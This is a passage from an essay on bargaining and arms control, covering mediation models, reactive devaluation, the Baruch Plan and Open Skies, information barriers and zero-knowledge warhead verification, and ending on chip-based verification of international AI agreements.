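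Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and they are disputing something worth 100, of which a war would destroy 20. Evenly matched sides expect 40 each from fighting. A strong side expects 66 against a weak one, which expects 14. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 53 on average, so it refuses an even split. If a mediator proposed 50 each to every pair, the three in four that include a strong side would fight.

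The mediator can do better by first asking each side in private how strong it is, and then following fixed rules.

| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 66 for the strong side and 34 for the weak in 27 cases out of 32, and 50 each in the other 5 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50 each one time in four, and otherwise quits, after which they fight |

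A strong side that receives a proposal of 50 each can't tell whether its rival is strong or is a weak one the mediator is protecting. The chance that the rival is strong is 8 in 13, which makes fighting worth exactly 50 on average, so the strong side can accept. A weak side gains nothing by claiming to be strong, because the mediator might then quit and leave it to fight a strong rival. Only two strong sides ever fight, and the chance of war falls from 75 per cent to just under 19. Hörner and colleagues prove that even an arbitrator with the power to enforce awards could not reduce the risk further. They also show that simple direct talks sometimes leave a higher risk of war, because a weak side is more reluctant to admit its weakness to its rival than to a discreet mediator.

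Under these rules, when both sides report that they are strong, the mediator must usually quit and let them fight, even though both would prefer 50 each to a war worth 40 each. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, had already objected to models of this kind, arguing that a real mediator who wanted peace would not let a war happen after learning how to prevent it. Hörner and colleagues argue that mediators and disputants do recognise the value of a credible threat to quit, but they accept that without one, mediation may be no better than direct talks.

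A mediator without independent information may therefore help rivals who are unsure which of them would win, if the threat to quit is credible. Such a mediator can't do much for rivals who are unsure only how much the other is willing to suffer.

### Why a party may believe a biased mediator

A mediator with independent information still has to convince the parties that the information is true. Suppose the mediator knows B's cost of fighting and wants only peace. The mediator will tell A that the cost is 2 even if it is 10, because A will then demand only 62 and B will certainly accept. A knows this and ignores the claim. Kydd argues that A should listen to a mediator who is on A's side. Such a mediator would encourage A to demand 70 if B's cost were 10, so A can trust its advice to settle for 62.

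In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands. He sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade. Russian sources said they had told President Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Russia was friendlier to Serbia than to NATO, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

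Two cases can't settle the matter, and the bombing had already given Milosevic a strong reason to concede. Kydd cites a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little. Bias is also a handicap in some kinds of mediation. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) considers mediators who try to convince each side that the other is trustworthy. In a single round of talks, a mediator biased towards one side is ineffective, and so is one who cares only about cooperation. An effective mediator has to care about the disputed issue but hold a moderate view of it.

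### The fear of looking weak

People sometimes hesitate to propose mediation that might help them because they think the other side will take the proposal as a sign of weakness. This can be a reasonable worry. Suppose A thinks B's cost of fighting is as likely to be 2 as 10. A demand of 70 would bring A only 60 on average, so A demands 62 and B keeps 38. If A believes that only a B with a cost of 10 would ask for a mediator, A will respond to a request by demanding 70, which leaves B with 30. B should therefore ask only if it expects to gain more than 8 from the mediator.

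But A learns something from the proposal only if tougher opponents don't make the same proposal. If everyone routinely proposed mediation, nobody would look weak for doing so. The Civil Justice Council's *ADR and Civil Justice* (2018) set this as a goal for the English courts: litigants should see an offer to mediate as "wise, culturally normal" and something the court expects.

Hazel Genn interviewed solicitors for her evaluation of the Central London pilot and found that they worried about showing weakness by accepting mediation. This fear may well have affected their advice to clients, but the interviews don't show whether opponents exploited offers to mediate.

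Fear of looking weak was probably not the main obstacle in small claims, since about as many people declined under the 2019 opt-out pilot, when neither party had to propose mediation. It may matter more in large commercial lawsuits, where experienced lawyers study each other's moves, and in wars, where an enemy who senses weakness can attack harder. Compulsory mediation removes the signal, because the other side learns nothing from a party's attendance.

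A government may worry just as much about what a refusal will suggest, as Bethmann Hollweg did when he feigned support for mediation in July 1914. When a rival has this reason to accept, its acceptance is poor evidence that it wants a settlement.

### Marking down a rival's offer

Even if neither side minds making an offer, the offer may look worse to the other side because of who made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger called this reactive devaluation in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991). In one study, Stillinger, Ross and colleagues asked passers-by in California about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and abolish the rest over about fifteen years. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed the plan, but the researchers credited it to different sources. When they named President Reagan,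 90 per cent of respondents thought it would favour the United States or treat both sides equally. The figure was 80 per cent when they named neutral analysts and 44 per cent when they named Gorbachev.

They found a similar effect at Stanford University, where students were demanding that the university sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. The students compared two partial concessions. Stanford could immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African police and army, or it could sell all the shares after two years if apartheid had not ended. When the students heard that Stanford was about to adopt the two-year plan, 85 per cent rated the immediate sale as the bigger concession. When they heard that it was about to adopt the immediate sale, only 40 per cent did. When neither plan was on offer, 69 per cent did.

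*Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) repeated the test in an ongoing conflict. Jewish Israelis rated a real plan by Israeli negotiators less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians.

People had reason to suspect a catch, because Gorbachev knew more than a Californian pedestrian about Soviet weapons and would hardly have proposed a plan he thought was bad for his own country. If we treat the figures as one person's degrees of belief, that person gave the plan an 80 per cent chance of being fair when it came from neutral analysts and a 44 per cent chance when it came from Gorbachev. They must then have thought Gorbachev about five times as likely to propose the plan if it was unfair as if it was fair. That is a strong assumption, because a Soviet leader worried about nuclear war or the cost of weapons could also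 gain from a fair plan, but it is not an absurd one for an American in the 1980s.

The Stanford result has a similar explanation. A university choosing between two concessions will probably offer the one that requires it to give up less, so students can infer something about the size of each from its choice. An experiment could show bias only if the source of an offer revealed nothing about the offer itself. For example, participants could watch a coin toss decide which side presents a plan that neither side wrote. If they still rated the plan lower when their rival presented it, they would be making a mistake.

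The result for the neutral source matters most for mediators. Crediting the plan to neutral analysts instead of Gorbachev recovered 36 of the 46 percentage points that separated him from Reagan. Mediators may therefore help by presenting one side's idea as their own, even if they have no private information to add. People might not give an AI mediator the same credit, though. And if a mediator only repackages one side's offers, the other side will eventually notice and discount the mediator's proposals too.

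## Unequal gains and agreements that may not hold

Two rivals who know each other's strength and are willing to use a mediator can still end up without one because they want different mediators. In the opening example, fighting over a prize of 100 is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Suppose one mediator usually proposes 54 for A, another usually proposes 66, and either would charge each side 1. A would end up with 53 under the first mediator and 65 under the second, while B would end up with 45 and 33. Both would do better with either mediator than by fighting, but A may refuse the first and B the second, each hoping the other will give way.

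Other tools favour one side too. A court that gives weight to old treaties helps the state with the older claim, and a limit on warships suits a country that relies on its army.

### Agreeing to cooperate, but on whose terms?

Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, studied how governments dealt with broadcasting, radio frequencies, telecommunications and satellite observation. In his view, their main problem was disagreement over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals where one side can gain only if another loses, rather than a failure to reach deals that would help everyone. In the example, moving A's share from 54 to 66 takes 12 from B and leaves the total unchanged.

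Power decided the outcome in both radio broadcasting and satellite observation. If two neighbouring countries broadcast on the same frequency, they jam each other, and neither can solve this alone. Governments therefore agreed on rules for allocating frequencies, and changed the rules as power shifted. But countries with satellites could photograph their neighbours without asking, so they had little reason to negotiate, and governments created no comparable rules for satellite observation.

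A party may also refuse a tool because it hopes to get something in return for agreeing to it. Weisiger suggests that some Russian officials would rather save nuclear arms control as a bargaining chip for talks about Ukraine. China may have a related reason for not answering Washington's hotline calls. The more the Americans stress the hotline's importance, the more resolve China can show by ignoring it.

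### Why a lasting agreement can take longer to reach

Many scholars of cooperation thought that rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time should find it easier to agree, because a cheater would lose years of benefits. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but points out that the terms of a lasting agreement also last, which makes it worth holding out for better ones.

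In his model, two states, A and B, first bargain over which of two agreements to adopt, and then decide whether to keep it. Suppose one trade agreement is worth £1 million a year to A and nothing to B, and the reverse is true of the other. Without an agreement, each state loses £5 million a year. Either can end the dispute at any time by accepting the agreement the other prefers.

If both sides discount the future by 10 per cent a year, £1 million a year for ever is worth £10 million today. That is what A gains if B gives way first. Waiting costs A £5 million a year, so it is worthwhile only if A expects B to give way at a rate of at least 50 per cent a year. B makes the same calculation about A. In the equilibrium with the longest delays, each gives way at exactly that rate, and the dispute lasts a year on average. If they discount the future by only 1 per cent a year, the gain is £100 million,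 and each will wait even if the other gives way at a rate of only 5 per cent a year.

The side that accepts the worse agreement might later cheat. Suppose cheating would bring it £10 million a year until the other side noticed, after which the agreement would collapse for good.

| | Future discounted by 10% a year | Future discounted by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement holds if the other side would notice cheating within | 4 years | 40 years |
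| Value today of getting the better agreement | £10 million | £100 million |
| Average delay before agreement | 1 year | 10 years |

The patient pair can trust each other with much weaker monitoring, but they take ten times as long to agree. On average, they lose exactly as much from the delay as the better agreement is worth, so neither does better than if it had given way on the first day. A still has no reason to give way at once, because that would leave it no better off.

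The model also has equilibria in which one side gives way immediately. If the two sides could split the difference and each knew how much delay hurt the other, they would probably compromise. But if each is unsure of this, a side may hold out to show that it can tolerate waiting. When delay does little harm, it has to hold out longer to show this.

Better verification can therefore make agreements easier to enforce but harder to negotiate. If the parties can enforce only one of two possible agreements, they have no reason to argue over which to choose. Once inspectors make both enforceable, each side may hold out for the one it prefers. A short trial agreement should be easier to negotiate because neither side would have to live with bad terms for long, but it also gives both sides less reason to comply.

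Fearon's best evidence comes from trade. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In talks over the following decades, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to concede on farm subsidies. Border disputes, where a settlement is expected to last indefinitely, also tend to drag on, while central banks often agree quickly on brief currency interventions. But a border usually matters more than a currency intervention, and Fearon acknowledges that leaders' patience is hard to measure.

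### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. President Truman had appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the country on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security and inspect or license the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it.

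The problem was the order of the steps. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little until later. It calls this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans could have stopped after the survey and kept both their bombs and what they had learned. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans didn't know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The plan asked the Soviet Union to reveal this information before the United States gave up much.

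Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States would have lost its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviet Union wasn't building any.

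Both plans were meant to end with no country owning atomic weapons, but each side's plan exposed the other to more danger before then. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, reports that American officials disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the staged approach. In December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could go no further.

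The two sides also fought over abolishing the Security Council veto, which mattered very little. Wallace and others pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the rest could threaten it with war whatever the Security Council decided. But by then Baruch had repeatedly told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

American leaders overestimated what they could expect without a deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and most policymakers didn't look more than about a decade ahead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. A better estimate might have made the Americans more flexible, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking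 alone could have saved the negotiations, since Stalin was determined to have a bomb.

### Open Skies

President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies at a summit in Geneva in July 1955. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange maps of all their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. This was supposed to make a surprise attack harder to prepare. Khrushchev called the proposal an "espionage plot", according to History's *Eisenhower Presents His Open Skies Plan*.

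Each side would have had the same right to fly, but the United States would have learned much more. Soviet agents could already find out a lot about American bases because American society was open. *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower* quotes Eisenhower as saying that the flights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians". The flights also might not have prevented a surprise attack. General LeMay, the commander of the American bomber force, said he could launch one against the Soviet Union no matter how many flights there were.

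The Soviet Union's refusal protected its secrets for only a few years. By the early 1960s both countries had reconnaissance satellites, and American Heritage notes that they came to accept observation from space without a formal agreement. According to Fearon, such an arrangement could last because either side could expect to lose its own satellites if it attacked the other's.

In 1992, after the Cold War, the United States, Russia and more than twenty other countries signed a treaty that allowed unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. The terms were more balanced than in 1955, because the two largest powers could already photograph each other from space and the treaty also gave pictures to countries without satellites. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025), by a former American defence official, attributes the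 American withdrawal to Russian violations. Because it had satellites, the United States lost less by leaving than most of its allies would have.

### Did they expect a refusal?

American officials assumed that the Soviet Union would probably reject Open Skies. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, saw arms control mainly as public relations. In a June 1955 memo, he argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon concludes that Dulles was holding out for better terms, and that Open Skies helped him resist public pressure for an agreement in the meantime.

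Some evidence also suggests that Eisenhower was sincere. In October 1955 he offered to accept the Soviet Union's proposal for inspection teams on the ground if the Soviets would accept the flights. In a 1960 speech reproduced by Alpha History, he said that he had been "ready instantly" to carry out the plan. The speech is weaker evidence than the offer, because the Soviet Union had just shot down an American spy plane and Eisenhower needed to justify the plane's mission.

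The motives behind the Baruch Plan were just as mixed. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the officials and scientists who drafted an earlier version believed it could work. Baruch was at best weakly committed, and one historian thinks he designed his changes as propaganda. By mid-1946 the American government had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating only for appearances.

Soviet leaders worried about appearances too. The historian David Holloway describes their correspondence in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested adding a clause about inspection, and Stalin approved it two days later. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain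 Stalin would not have given it up.

A government can expect the other side to refuse its proposal without wanting a refusal. The United States would probably have been delighted if the Soviet Union had accepted Open Skies, because it would have gained valuable photographs. So would the Soviet Union if the United States had accepted Gromyko's plan and destroyed its bombs. President Nixon's instruction to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning multiple warheads was different, because Soviet acceptance might have forced him to give up missiles he wanted.

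In both cases, each side turned down terms that its rival had written to suit itself, so neither is a good example of a government refusing something that would plainly have helped it. Such offers don't always work as propaganda either. A few months after the Geneva summit, Soviet leaders showed no sign of being under pressure, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* argued that America's public commitment to the plan had become a handicap in negotiations.

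### Sharing knowledge to avoid a race

Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had suggested a different bargain in September 1945, just before he retired. The Soviet Union would not develop atomic weapons, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. Stimson didn't say how anyone would enforce the bargain.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model when a bargain like this could work, with a race to build transformative AI in mind. In their model, a leader and a laggard make discoveries over time. Each discovery brings some benefit, though some also cause accidents that hurt both sides. Whoever reaches a major milestone first gains a lot, and the other loses. The leader can offer to share some discoveries if the laggard stays out of the race.

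Whether the leader and the laggard can agree depends on the gap between them. If small discoveries are worth little, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete, provided the laggard is far enough behind. If small discoveries are worth more and the stakes of finishing first are high, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Under some conditions the gap must be neither too small nor too large, presumably because a laggard that is almost level would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead doesn't need to offer anything. This may partly explain the failure to agree in 1946, when American leaders greatly overestimated their lead.

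The laggard would have good reason to refuse if the leader offered to pay it not to race. Suppose the leader offers 10 a year, and after five years the laggard will be too far behind to catch up, so the leader will stop paying. The laggard can then expect 50 at most, however long the leader promises to pay, and should refuse if racing is worth more. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can work even if neither side can perfectly monitor the other.

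They compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and got help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and only nine have. But many of the others had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and some critics think civilian help has spread weapons technology. The model also assumes that both sides can measure how much knowledge the leader has shared, which would be much harder than counting money.

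### When the peace does not last

Mediators who use money or threats to get a settlement can face the same problem as a leader who pays a laggard. Suppose A expects 50 from fighting, but B refuses to concede more than 46. A mediator promises A aid worth 6, and A signs because the total of 52 is better than 50. When the aid stops, A is left with 46 and prefers to fight. If B expects this, it has a reason to refuse the mediator's help, especially if it would have to disarm first.

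The political scientist Kyle Beardsley has found a pattern like this in international crises. Mediation makes the parties more likely to reach an agreement at first, but the peace tends to be more fragile in the long run, particularly if the mediator relied on pressure. Mediators may also get the disputes most likely to break out again, so some of these failures probably have other causes. Even a party that expects a settlement to fail may want a few years of peace.

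Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, explains long insurgencies partly by a commitment problem, in which a government that is weak today may later be strong enough to break the terms it offered the rebels. The usual remedy is to threaten retaliation. This can work in trade, where a country can restore its tariffs if its partner cheats, but rebels who have handed in their weapons may never get another chance to fight. They may refuse a mediator's fair proposal because they fear the government will later break it.

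### Rivals who want opposite things

Trachtenberg thinks the main obstacle is conflicting aims, not the terms or guarantees of an agreement. In his view, the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia want to replace it and are building up their forces to do so. He thinks no treaty can reconcile these aims, and quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. He favours keeping lines of communication open but not negotiating limits.

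Hostile aims make agreement harder but don't rule it out unless the hostility is extreme. Suppose A and B each count every point the other loses as half a point gained. A will now refuse any share below about 57, and B will refuse to concede more than about 63, so the bargaining range shrinks from 20 points to about 7. If each cares as much about the other's loss as about its own gain, only a settlement of exactly 60 is left.

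*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons adversaries have signed arms limits: to get rid of weapons, to make a surprise attack less tempting, and to gain an advantage. Britain and the United States used the naval treaties between the world wars to hold Japan to six tons of warships for every ten of their own. The Nixon administration combined all three purposes in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles.

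Trachtenberg uses the same treaty as evidence for his own view. American officials hoped that if their cities were vulnerable, the Soviet Union would see less need for large nuclear forces, but the largest Soviet build-up of missiles that could threaten American forces came afterwards. This disappointed some of the treaty's supporters, but it doesn't show that the two countries could not agree. They also worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes. Both could want fewer nuclear-armed countries without abandoning their larger aims.

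His pessimism is better supported when a weapon is both powerful and hard to replace. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground tests, and SALT I let each superpower add warheads to its missiles, so both treaties left them other ways to compete.

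## Devices that hide secrets but that both sides must trust

Coe and Vaynman's model implies that arms rivals could always make a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. Engineers have tried to approximate such inspections with information barriers, devices that examine a secret object and output only a yes or no. Most of this work concerns nuclear warheads. Danagoulian writes in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena (and other adventures in nuclear security)* that treaty partners don't check whether the other side is dismantling real warheads rather than fakes.

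### From radiation to a green light

Plutonium gives off gamma rays, whose energies depend on its mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter versions of the element), and neutrons, which help show how much plutonium there is. An inspector with an ordinary detector could therefore learn secrets about a weapon's design. An information barrier locks the detector in a shielded cabinet with a computer, which compares the readings with limits both sides have agreed on and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

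*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes three tests that American, Russian and international experts chose. They check whether a container holds plutonium, whether it has less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as in weapons material, and whether the mass of plutonium is above an agreed minimum. If the minimum were 2 kg, a container with 2.1 kg and one with 4 kg would both produce a green light.

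The minimum has to stay fixed. If inspectors could choose a new one for each measurement, every answer would halve the range of possible masses. Ten answers would narrow a 10 kg range to about 10 grams.

With a fixed list of tests, the owner also knows exactly what a fake needs to pass, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. The alternative is to compare each item with a template, a detailed radiation fingerprint of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This can distinguish one type of warhead from another and show whether someone has removed material. But the fingerprint is secret, and the inspector needs some reason to believe that the warhead used to make the template was real.

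### Who touches the machine last?

The warhead's owner has to be sure that the machine leaks no secrets, which engineers call certification, and the inspector has to be sure that its answer is true, which they call authentication. For Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2001), authentication includes assurance that the equipment has no hidden features that would let the wrong material pass.

It is fairly easy to build a device that protects the owner's secrets, or one whose result the inspector can trust. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain that doing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to examine the machine in private. An inspector who had it last could add a hidden transmitter, and an owner who had it last could add a switch that turns the light green. The barrier that protects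 the owner's secrets makes the inspector's position worse, because it also hides most of the evidence that might expose a fake.

*Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes what could happen if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, supplied the equipment. The United States or Russia would test it by methods they would not disclose. If they approved it, the agency would have to make sure they had not tampered with it. If they rejected it, they might not explain why or even return it.

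A simple design helps both sides. Langner and colleagues specified a machine that had no hard drive, kept its program on read-only chips, and held secret readings only in memory that was erased when the power went off. If anyone broke into the machine during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cut the power. The machine also had an open mode that let inspectors see raw data from unclassified test material. The measuring equipment received no signal about which mode the machine was in, so it should have worked the same way in both.

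This is good but not conclusive evidence that the machine works. Inspectors can test it only on unclassified material, which may be quite unlike the contents of a warhead. A rigged machine could measure the test material correctly and still turn green for a fake warhead.

MacArthur and colleagues suggest that the two sides design the machine together and build several copies. The owner examines all of them. The inspector then picks one at random to use on the warhead and takes others home to dismantle, so nobody has to dismantle the copy that will be exposed to the secrets.

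Suppose there are ten copies and the inspector takes three home. If the owner has rigged two of the ten, there is a 13 per cent chance that a rigged copy measures the warhead and the inspector finds nothing wrong with the three taken home, and a 53 per cent chance that the inspector catches the owner. Rigging only one copy, or more than two, does not improve the owner's chance of cheating undetected.

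These odds assume that an inspector who opens a rigged copy will notice the tampering. They also assume that inspectors can guard the chosen machine inside the owner's building, which MacArthur and colleagues consider extremely difficult. Choosing at random doesn't help if all ten copies share the same flaw.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began to study how the agency could monitor plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. Once a country had submitted plutonium, it could not simply take it back. Thomas Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the experts considered four levels of ambition, the highest of which was to follow warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. They settled on the second level. The agency would accept plutonium whose shape was secret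 without trying to prove that it came from a warhead, so a machine would only have to recognise weapons-grade plutonium.

American engineers demonstrated one prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999 and another a year later. Langner and colleagues report that the prototypes had intermittent faults in secure mode but not in open mode. The engineers lost a lot of time looking for the causes because the machines gave them no diagnostic information in secure mode. An inspector who saw a red light in that mode could not have known whether the machine was broken or the item was fake.

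By November 2001, according to Shea, the two governments were about to agree on a model treaty with the agency, and had largely settled how inspections would start at one storage site in each country. But the new Bush administration did not support the international disarmament agenda that included the project, and President Putin's government was less keen than its predecessor. In 2002 they declared the study a success and ended it before the agency had inspected any plutonium under it.

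The project's final report was generous in saying that the experts had "found no technical problem" that would prevent the agency from doing the job. Mayhew reports that the parties were still debating how to authenticate the equipment, although they had agreed that all three should design, build and test it together. They also had not agreed on what would make plutonium permanently unusable for weapons. American and Russian scientists kept working on a prototype after 2002, and by 2010 they had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. That dealt with the owner's fear of leaks, but the agency would still have had to make sure that the device's answers were true.

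Even so, the machine was probably not the main reason the project ended. Cost was not a large obstacle either, since one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year. The governments had never promised to submit any particular amount of plutonium, and Mayhew thinks calling the project a feasibility study made it too easy to abandon. Much of the benefit would have gone to countries without nuclear weapons, which wanted proof that the superpowers were disarming. Washington and Moscow would have gained some goodwill and a working system for a later treaty. If they didn't expect such a treaty, they had little reason to let inspectors near their plutonium.

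### A pretend bomb in Norway

Britain and Norway later tried out a whole inspection, including an information barrier they had designed together. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a June 2009 exercise at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. To reduce the risk of spreading weapons knowledge, the countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", which was dismantling a nuclear bomb called Odin, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. British inspectors from "Luvania" came to watch.

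The inspectors used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. Both teams finished highly confident that they had met their obligations. But the hosts supplied all the equipment used inside the laboratory, and the teams only pretended to authenticate it. Some of the seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host staff, so some could take measurements unsupervised.

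None of the checks could show that the object was an Odin bomb rather than something else emitting the right radiation. Norway and Britain call this the "initialization problem". Even a perfect chain of seals and cameras can show only that the object that came out was the same one that went in, not that it was a warhead.

The host was less helpful in December 2010, when Norwegians inspected a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The British team was told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that the inspectors received no plans of the building and could not find out how the containers were made. They left without fully understanding what the building was for, and could not work out how to stop the host from fooling the radiation detector. The confidence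 reached in 2009 had evidently depended a good deal on Torland's cooperation.

In 2012 the two countries tested their barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and then improved its accuracy. They wrote its software in two programming languages to see which would be easier to authenticate. By 2015 it could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but they still described it as a research tool, and they had only a hypothetical treaty to apply it to. They had also not solved the problem of authenticating the equipment and then guarding it, a process they called elaborate and time-consuming.

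### Bubbles instead of a computer

An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid measuring it at all. Their proposal, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), uses an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

They had earlier explained the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks any nine pairs. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts both. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly did too. Bob can't work out how many marbles came from the bags, because he doesn't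 know how many were already in the buckets. If Alice rigged one pair, there is only a one in ten chance that Bob left it unchecked.

With warheads, neutrons do the work of the marbles. The detectors are tubes of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons pass through, so there are no electronics to hack. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, give the steps:

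1. The two sides choose a reference warhead, perhaps one that the inspector picks from a deployed missile. They also agree on the number of bubbles that every detector should show at the end.
2. The owner works out in private how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce in each detector, and preloads the detector with the rest.
3. The inspector chooses the angle and energy of the neutron beam, and then decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes with which warhead.
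4. They expose each warhead to the beam and count the bubbles. If the counts match the agreed number, apart from random variation, the warhead passes.
5. The inspector tests some of the used detectors to make sure they work, and can repeat the whole procedure from another angle.

Suppose the agreed number is 1,000, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles in one detector. The owner preloads 700. A genuine warhead brings the total to about 1,000, which is what the detector would show if there were no warhead, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles brings the total to 1,100, which would look suspicious because the count normally varies by about 32 either way.

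The preload has to vary randomly too. If the owner always preloaded exactly 700 bubbles, only the other 300 would vary, and the inspector could estimate that number from the spread of the totals.

An owner with a fake warhead could preload one set of detectors to match it. But the inspector pairs the detector sets with the warheads, so if there is one fake and one reference warhead, each round has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the fake. The owner has only about a 3 per cent chance of getting through five rounds undetected. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

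These figures assume that a mismatch always shows up. Philippe and colleagues allow for a chance *β* that it doesn't. With *n* items, including the reference, the owner's chance of escaping in one round is at most

1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

With ten items and a *β* of 10 per cent, this comes to 19 per cent.

They then tried the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. They used seven detectors, one angle and one beam energy, and tested one pattern that matched the reference and four that didn't. The method confirmed the match without revealing the layout, and could pick out patterns that differed significantly. This tested the physics, but a few metal cubes are much simpler than a warhead, and nobody was trying to cheat.

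Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the original proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They point out that the items could all match because they are all empty containers. The initialization problem therefore remains, since the inspector still needs one warhead known to be genuine and has to keep track of it between inspections.

They also warn that mistakes can leak secrets. If the neutron beam failed to switch on in the example above, the inspector would see the 700 preloaded bubbles and could work out the other 300. If the warhead stood slightly out of line, its edges could show up in the counts. Errors too small to notice in one test might add up over many inspections. A computer can repeat a cryptographic proof in seconds, but each of these measurements could take from tens of minutes to hours.

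The group liked having the inspector choose the detectors late, an approach that could also be useful with other equipment. It gives inspectors some control over the test without letting them see the data. However, no treaty has used the method. It would be most useful in a treaty that limited warheads themselves, and nuclear states have so far avoided such treaties.

### Chips that report on their owners

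An agreement to limit AI might require rivals to show how they use their most powerful chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers chips that record their own work, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A chip's own records could be the most informative, but they are only as trustworthy as the chip. China would have to trust a chip designed by an American company, and the United States would have to trust it after years in a Chinese data centre.

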